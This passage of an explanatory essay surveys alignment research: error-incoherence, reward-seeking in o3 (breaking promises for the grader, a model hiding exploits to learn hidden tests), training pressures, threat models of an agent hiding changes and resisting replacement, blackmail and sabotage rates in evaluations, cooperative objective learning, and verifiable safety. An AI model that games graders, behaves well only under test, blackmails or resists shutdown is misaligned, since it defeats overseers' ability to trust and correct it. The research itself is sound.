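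Hägele and colleagues suggest that this happens because random deviations accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them, but they did not test this explanation. Averaging several answers is one correction. When they averaged answers from multiple attempts by o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same. Averaging is of little help once an agent has done something irreversible, such as deleting the wrong file.

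Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was rather noisy.

### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also built a small test case in which they knew the right objective. They used a bowl-shaped function of four variables, much steeper in some directions than in others. An ordinary program descended it in small steps from 20,000 starting points. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each step from the current position. These networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

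After training, each network ran on its own, taking each step from where its last one ended. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of steps. If advanced AI developed in the same way, its remaining failures would come mostly from unreliable pursuit of the right goal. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents, giving the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

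### The dispute over "incoherence"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM) argues that the study's measure of incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as highly incoherent because nearly all its error is variance. But it would make hardly any errors, and nobody should infer that it would be bad at pursuing a goal against people's interests. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

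RobertM also disputes the result on size. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3, incoherence fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions. The small networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they lacked the ability to reach it, and RobertM points out that this kind of bias is very different from having a different goal.

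Another argument in the paper is that almost no dynamical systems are optimizers, so nobody should expect AI to become one without considerable effort. RobertM replies, quoting an answer from Claude, that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either. Training is a directed search for useful systems, and AI companies are making the kind of effort described in the argument.

A second critic questioned the comparison between long and short attempts at the same question. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can support more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

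The researchers agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, because they had measured only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next. They had not measured how few errors it makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. They changed the term to "error-incoherence" and conceded that they had overstated what their results imply for superintelligence.

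They stood by their main finding about length, and by the weaker claim that greater capability does not consistently make errors more coherent. They also argued that companies train models to make fewer errors, without any particular pressure on whether the remaining errors are bias or variance. They answered the objection that they had ignored deceptive systems by saying that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted.

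That last answer works only if the deception affects the results researchers measure. A system that behaves well whenever it might be under test would make no such errors for them to count. The finding about length is still useful because it appeared in every setting and long tasks matter most for agents. The evidence on size is too mixed to support a forecast in either direction.

### Working for the grader

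In the tasks that Hägele and colleagues chose, the scoring matched what people wanted. Where it does not match, they would instead worry that the gap between the training objective and the intended one will become the main source of error, because variance and accidental bias should both shrink as models become more capable.

In training, an automated grader scores the model's output to produce the reward. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, just as Hubinger and colleagues' two maze networks act alike as long as every door is red.

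Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell these habits apart by changing what a model believes:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, from a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers prefer the opposite.
2. They train a copy of the model on these documents.
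3. They train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
4. They give both copies the same tasks. The more a model's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking it is.

The documents need to describe a conflict between the grader and the developers, because if they described only the grader, a model might assume that the developers wanted the same thing and comply for their sake. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

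They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
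| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was very honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so a test that rewarded honesty would have made it look safe. The researchers found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations that involved only style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, o3 increasingly chose the grader over other authorities, while its choices between those other authorities changed comparatively little.

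Learning to cheat on tests seems to make a model shift further towards its grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned in training to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. They also report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with its ReAct agent. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's hidden tests contained.

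These results are good evidence for the behaviour claim in one kind of setting. Knowing what the later o3 believed about its grader made it much easier to predict whether the model would break its promise. The results also give weak support to the architecture claim, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and acts on that representation. But they did not look for a search process, and a model could simply have learned to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Their test also cannot show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

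Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements apply only to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, and that the versions of o3 had received no safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not undermine the finding about o3, but it suggests that training with rewards is not enough on its own to produce reward-seeking.

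Reward-seeking and high variance can also occur together. OpenAI describes how a model may recognize that it is in an alignment test, where the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. If a model made a different guess on each run about what the grader rewards, it would behave inconsistently while always pursuing reward. An observer who saw only the results would attribute the failures to variance, so high error-incoherence does not prove that a system has no goal.

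### Why training might favour such a habit

By late 2026, researchers had begun to describe some of the conditions under which the pressure claim holds, using mathematics borrowed from evolutionary biology.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, in which a trait spreads according to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task and four pass. Three of the passing attempts and one of the failing attempts include thinking about what the tests will check. The average of trait times reward is 3/8, and the product of the two averages is ½ × ½ = ¼, so the covariance is 3/8 − ¼ = ⅛. Because the covariance is positive, thinking about the tests will become more common, although nobody rewarded it. A trait that appears in none of the attempts cannot spread.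 In the paper's toy model, a trait with no influence on reward becomes more or less common depending on its correlation with something that does influence reward.

The starting frequency of a behaviour therefore matters as much as how well it pays. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for a common training method, GRPO, which has a model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. With each batch of attempts, the weight of a behaviour, on a logarithmic scale, grows by

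κη · π · Ā.

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage over the group, and κη is a constant for the training set-up. A trick that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1 grows by 0.01κη, while a habit that appears in half of them with an advantage of only 0.1 grows by 0.05κη, five times as fast. A related formula for reward, with the constant fitted to a single run, produced forecasts that correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

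Diverse training might favor a general habit over many specific ones because it reinforces the general habit more often. Suppose training includes 100 kinds of task, each with its own best trick. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced about once in every 100 tasks. Working out what the grader checks could help with all of them, so it could be reinforced every time. *Physics of RL* finds, in a mathematical toy model, that more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first, though the rarer it is, the more diverse the training has to be.

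But trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it should spread as well as reward-seeking except where graders don't reward what users want. Which strategy wins would then depend on how common each is at the start and how often graders make mistakes that a model can exploit, and developers have some control over both. This makes the pressure claim more specific than it was in 2019, since it now concerns particular habits under particular conditions, and researchers can test it on saved versions of a model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, introduces a formal framework to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports that the framework held up across different training set-ups and models.

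### Three threat models for the same agent

Marklund and colleagues' energy-grid agent, with its score for outages and simulation tests, can illustrate three threat models.

A fixed-goal planner has a goal that its developers did not intend and pursues it in every situation. It would loosen the safety thresholds whenever that served its goal, hide the change from anyone who might reverse it, and resist replacement for the reasons behind instrumental convergence. An inconsistent improviser has no such goal. It might misread a log one night and delete a vital file, though it would have handled the same log correctly on most other nights. A hybrid pursues an unintended goal consistently, but only in some contexts. It might give engineers honest advice in conversation but tamper with the simulator when a task comes with tests and a score, because that kind of task resembles its training.

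| Threat model | If the same task is repeated | If nobody seems to be checking | Safeguards it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal planner | Failures serve the same goal | It may pursue the goal more openly | Limited access, and monitoring that assumes the agent may be hiding something |
| Inconsistent improviser | Failures differ | Little changes | Repeated attempts, second opinions and reversible actions |
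| Hybrid | Failures are alike in some contexts and scattered in others | Its behaviour is hard to predict, because the aim depended on a grader | Better graders, and tests in every context where the agent will work |

A safeguard against one kind of failure can be useless against another. If an agent chooses a harmful action at random in 10% of attempts, a majority of three copies will vote for it only 2.8% of the time. But if the agent chooses the action because it serves a goal that all three copies share, they will all vote for it. Monitoring for concealment does little to stop an agent that makes a mistake openly but acts faster than anyone can step in.

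The hybrid complicates assurance, meaning the evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker may score well on alignment tests because it is good at predicting what they reward. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test, and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. Training against the bad behaviour may not help much if the model learns only that graders penalize it in certain settings. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Their own method avoids part of the problem by changing a model's beliefs before the test instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

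Some evidence suggests that developers can reinforce good habits in a similar way. OpenAI reports that rewarding a set of beneficial traits in training also improved alignment more broadly. But a model's better behaviour in tests could come from better aims or from a better understanding of what the tests reward, so these results also need a check like Højmark and colleagues'.

The hybrid fits the evidence on current language-model agents best. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, its term for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of these motives and that the others carry different risks. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes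 describing models by their cognitive patterns, the computations that influence their actions and that particular contexts can activate. Under that description, asking whether a model has a goal is less useful than asking which contexts activate which patterns, and how strongly.

This fits the later version of o3, which had a clear aim in a coding task with a grader but might have none in an ordinary conversation. It also makes Turner's picture of trained reflexes more worrying, because one of those reflexes can be to work out what somebody is checking. A language model can do that in an unfamiliar task, where Pengi's gates would have had no response.

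The fixed-goal planner remains possible, since a system that hid its goal well could look like any of the three. The argument about varied training also suggests that a hybrid may become consistent in more contexts as developers add more kinds of task. For now, the clearest evidence of consistent unintended aims comes from coding tasks with automated scoring, where agents can also run commands and change files.

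## From reward functions to written guidance, 2016 to 2026

Automated scores had misled much simpler agents years earlier. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points for hitting targets along the course. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts that the program learned to score highly by spinning in circles around some of the targets and never finished the race.

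Some invented figures show why. Suppose a race takes two minutes and passes 20 targets worth 10 points each, and each target reappears a few seconds after the boat hits it. A boat that finishes the race collects 200 points. A boat that circles three targets every six seconds collects 600 in the same time and can keep going. A 1,000-point bonus for finishing wouldn't fix this without a time limit, because the boat could circle for an hour, collect 18,000 points, and then finish for the bonus. The learning algorithm worked properly, but the points were only a stand-in for racing well. Herbert also relied on a stand-in, a broken infrared beam that indicated a drink can in its hand, but it never looked for other ways to break the beam, whereas the learning algorithm did look for other ways to collect points.

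### Leaving the objective open

One response was to stop giving the machine a finished objective. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward function would explain their behaviour. They thought the technique needed two changes. First, the robot should learn what the person wants without adopting the same goal for itself, so that watching someone make coffee every morning doesn't lead it to try to get coffee for itself. Second, the person should be able to teach the robot deliberately, because someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never stops to show where the spare coffee is.

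They therefore describe a game between a person and a robot. In each round, both see the state of the world s, the person takes an action a, and the robot takes an action b. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total of

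R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward in round t, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rounds.

In their example, the two make office supplies. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below ⅓, two paperclips if it is above ⅔, and otherwise one of each. The robot needs only the average θ that fits what it saw:

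| The person makes | Average θ | Value of 90 staples | Value of 50 of each | Value of 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | ⅙ | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| One of each | ½ | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | ⅚ | 15 | 50 | 75 |

The game also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so someone who considered only their own output would make two staples. A robot that expected this would infer that θ is below ½ and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in their own output to gain 4.1 in the robot's, and the robot has to interpret their action as a message about θ.

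Uncertainty about its objective can also give a robot a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this idea to a robot that a person can switch off. For example, a robot might estimate that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts immediately, the average result is 2. If it waits and the person allows the action only when it is good, the average is 6. A robot that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by waiting. But a robot that is more uncertain than it needs to be is less useful.

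Under this approach, designers still specify an objective, but less directly. They choose the possible values of θ, the starting probabilities, and a theory of how people's actions reveal what they want. If the person also cares about noise and no value of θ represents it, the robot will never learn this. It may also become nearly certain of the wrong objective, which leaves it little reason to wait for the person. The theory of people's actions matters too. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot did best when it expected people to choose fairly well, and worse when it expected them to choose perfectly or at random.

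Intractability was again a problem. In general, the time needed to find the best pair of policies for two agents with private information can grow doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that their game is exponentially easier because θ is its only private information, but it can still be very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described these games as intractable until then and presented a faster method.

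### Contracts that nobody can finish

Hadfield-Menell then worked with the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield on why designers keep getting rewards wrong. They compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would fix the payment for every action in every circumstance, and economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one. For example, the parties to a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 probably don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

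People leave gaps in contracts because they cannot foresee everything, covering every case costs too much, and courts could not verify some conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these reasons in reward design and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

If so, designers should sometimes reward a measurable result less strongly than they could. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. In a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward but making room for other drivers is not, so a strong reward for speed could make the car less considerate of them.

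The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns rewards for moving boxes across a room. After training, somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not mention vases. A person hired to move the boxes would walk around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases either, because law and custom fill in what the contract leaves out. If they broke the vase, they would expect to pay for the damage, lose their good name or feel guilty.

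A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" would not replace this knowledge. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase might also be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that machines will need to be able to consult a community's norms, because designers cannot write every norm into a machine, just as people cannot write a complete contract.

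Agre's walkers filled the gaps in their directions in much the same way, but they already wanted to reach the station. In the contract comparison, an employee who doesn't care about vases still has a reason to be careful, because he has to pay for any he breaks, but a machine might know the custom and have no reason to follow it.

### Tea, ladders and mistaken beliefs

Reward functions are awkward to write. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) tested whether a simpler kind of objective would help. They returned to classical planning, where actions have deterministic effects, described by add and delete lists, and a goal is just a set of facts. They found that one cause of misspecification remains. People choose a goal by imagining what the machine will do with it, and they may be wrong about the machine.

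Suppose someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses poor tea leaves from the bottom of the cupboard, but the user wanted good ones. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if the robot has at least one plan that achieves it without achieving the user's true goal. By this definition, "make tea" is misaligned even if the robot chooses the good leaves.

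Asking the user whether they want anything else would not solve this, because people omit conditions they cannot imagine the robot violating, such as that the tea should contain water. So the robot follows a plan the user has suggested. It puts a ladder by the cupboard, climbs it, takes the good leaves and makes the tea.

The robot can't execute this plan because it can't climb ladders, which the user doesn't know. But it can simulate the plan in the user's mistaken model of the robot to see what the user expects to be true at the end. The expected facts include tea made with good leaves and a ladder beside the cupboard. The true goal must be among them, so the robot can ask about particular facts, learn that the ladder doesn't matter, and find its own way to get the leaves.

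This method implements plan-as-communication with the tools of classical planning. The robot has to separate what the user wants from the user's ideas about how to get it, which also guards against the error of the designer who gave a pen-fetching robot points for entering the kitchen. The method requires a model of what the user believes about the robot, and it currently assumes that the user and the robot describe the world with the same list of possible facts. Suchman's photocopier had no model of its users' beliefs, so it could not detect that the pair with the three-page document thought it copied one page at a time.

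### Guidance in ordinary language

Language models made it practical to specify behaviour in prose. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends its models to have. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses the 20,000-word document in both supervised learning, where a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning.

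OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it reorganized on 29 October 2026 around five values for its models: serving what people intend, minimizing harm, being open and truthful, strengthening people's ability to decide for themselves, and taking care in their work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models now taking more consequential actions and needing good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped much of its detailed style guidance and added advice on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people intend. The Model Spec still has an order of authority, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work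 within both.

The passage on literal obedience comes closest to the old dispute about plans. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides" what a person really wants takes away their agency. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide after reflection as their actual decision. Agre's arcade players had more freedom than this and sometimes turned right without comment when their partner shouted "left".

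OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not as something for its models to pursue autonomously. A model that did pursue so broad a goal autonomously would be much closer to the agent in the optimizer model.

Mowshowitz says OpenAI's Model Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character and virtue. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That is a serious weakness because the document is meant to cover situations it doesn't list.

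Suchman had argued that longer instructions only give the reader more words to interpret. OpenAI encountered a mild form of this problem when it had one model grade whether other models' answers complied with the Spec. In theory the Spec was all the grader needed, but it graded more accurately when researchers added a short note about the point at issue, for example that the answer had to be a single haiku.

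Written guidance can still work where a reward function would fail, because the model reading it has learned a great deal about vases and employees from human writing. The guidance can therefore leave things unstated, as contracts do. But its success then depends on training the model to act on what it has learned.

### Teaching a model why

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training models to behave well. Their tests place a model in a fictional organization where it can pursue a goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something unethical. It could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved:

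| Additional training material | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it behaves well and reasons about its ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the material, although the advice looked quite different from the tests, because in it a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them. The copy of the model trained on the advice also did best in a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where training on test-like dilemmas had not helped.

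These results are good evidence that examples of the right action are not enough, but they don't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving better answers. Claude produced the advice by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target situations like those in the tests. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

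Training a model directly on the test cases resembles wiring Pengi, which worked in the arrangements its designers had prepared for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Seven months after this study, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found some material that carried over to a limited set of tests, while their direct training failed in the way Lindsey describes.

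Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to check a model that has learned to give good reasons, because the reasons it writes may not be the ones that determine what it does.

Reinforcement learning reintroduces an explicit objective. To make a model better at programming, for example, developers may reward code that passes a set of tests. The tests are a formal standard of success, but like the boat's points, they are only a stand-in for what people want. A grader that judges answers against a written document still produces a score, and training increases that score.

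Kutasov and colleagues accept that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if the training tasks encourage it, and they think developers also have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. So in practice, a model's specification includes its graders as well as its written guidance. Where the two conflict, the experiments on o3 suggest that the model may follow the grader.

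### Specifications that a machine can check

Another group of researchers wants more formality. It includes Stuart Russell, who also worked on the cooperative game with a hidden θ. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that no amount of testing gives enough assurance for very capable systems, since testers can miss a failure and a system may recognize that it is being tested. They compare AI to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Failures became rare only after engineers had a better theory.

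Their proposal combines a world model that predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification in that model. For the agent that maintains an energy grid, the world model would predict how sensor thresholds affect blackouts. The specification might limit the yearly probability of a large blackout, and the verifier would have to approve any change to the software.

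Unlike the boat's reward, such a specification must be one that a system can satisfy completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this so that the system has no reason to keep optimizing after that point. In that respect, the specification is closer to a STRIPS goal than to an objective that scores outcomes by degrees.

They rank specifications from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 2 is prose that a black-box AI system interprets, and the constitution and the Model Spec appear to belong there. Engineers already routinely write Level 3 specifications, which are formal rules for limited properties, such as a robot not colliding with anything.

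Like the classical planners, the programme needs a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the model need not be complete, because it has to cover only effects that matter to the specification, and that it can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is one in 10,000 and about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. Long tasks therefore require extremely accurate models.

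They also argue that an AI system must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The theorem by Richens and colleagues partly supports this by showing that agents that succeed at many long tasks contain such models. But the existence of a model inside a network doesn't mean that people can read and audit it. An agent could also do great harm with accurate knowledge of only a few things, while a guarantee has to cover every relevant effect.

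The problem of connecting symbols to things arises again with words like "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the specification in logic and using trained networks to link human concepts to physical states (Level 4). People would not have to define everything by hand, but the guarantee would depend on whether the networks had learned the right concept. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

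Human behaviour is harder still to model. They propose that the model include a set of things each person might do, rather than a prediction, and that the verifier show the system is safe whatever people choose. This is a sound way to handle ignorance, but it brings back a question that planners had learned to avoid. Kambhampati and Nau pointed out that a planner doesn't need to know what holds in every possible order of its steps, because it needs only one order that works. A verifier does have to answer that kind of question, because its guarantee must hold in every case the model allows.

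Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will make such proofs much easier to produce, and they would accept a bound on the probability of failure where a full proof is out of reach. Within a single system, they would use strict models for the engineered parts and weaker ones for people. For the energy grid, the assurance would be strongest for the sensors and switches and weakest for what the agent might persuade an engineer to do.
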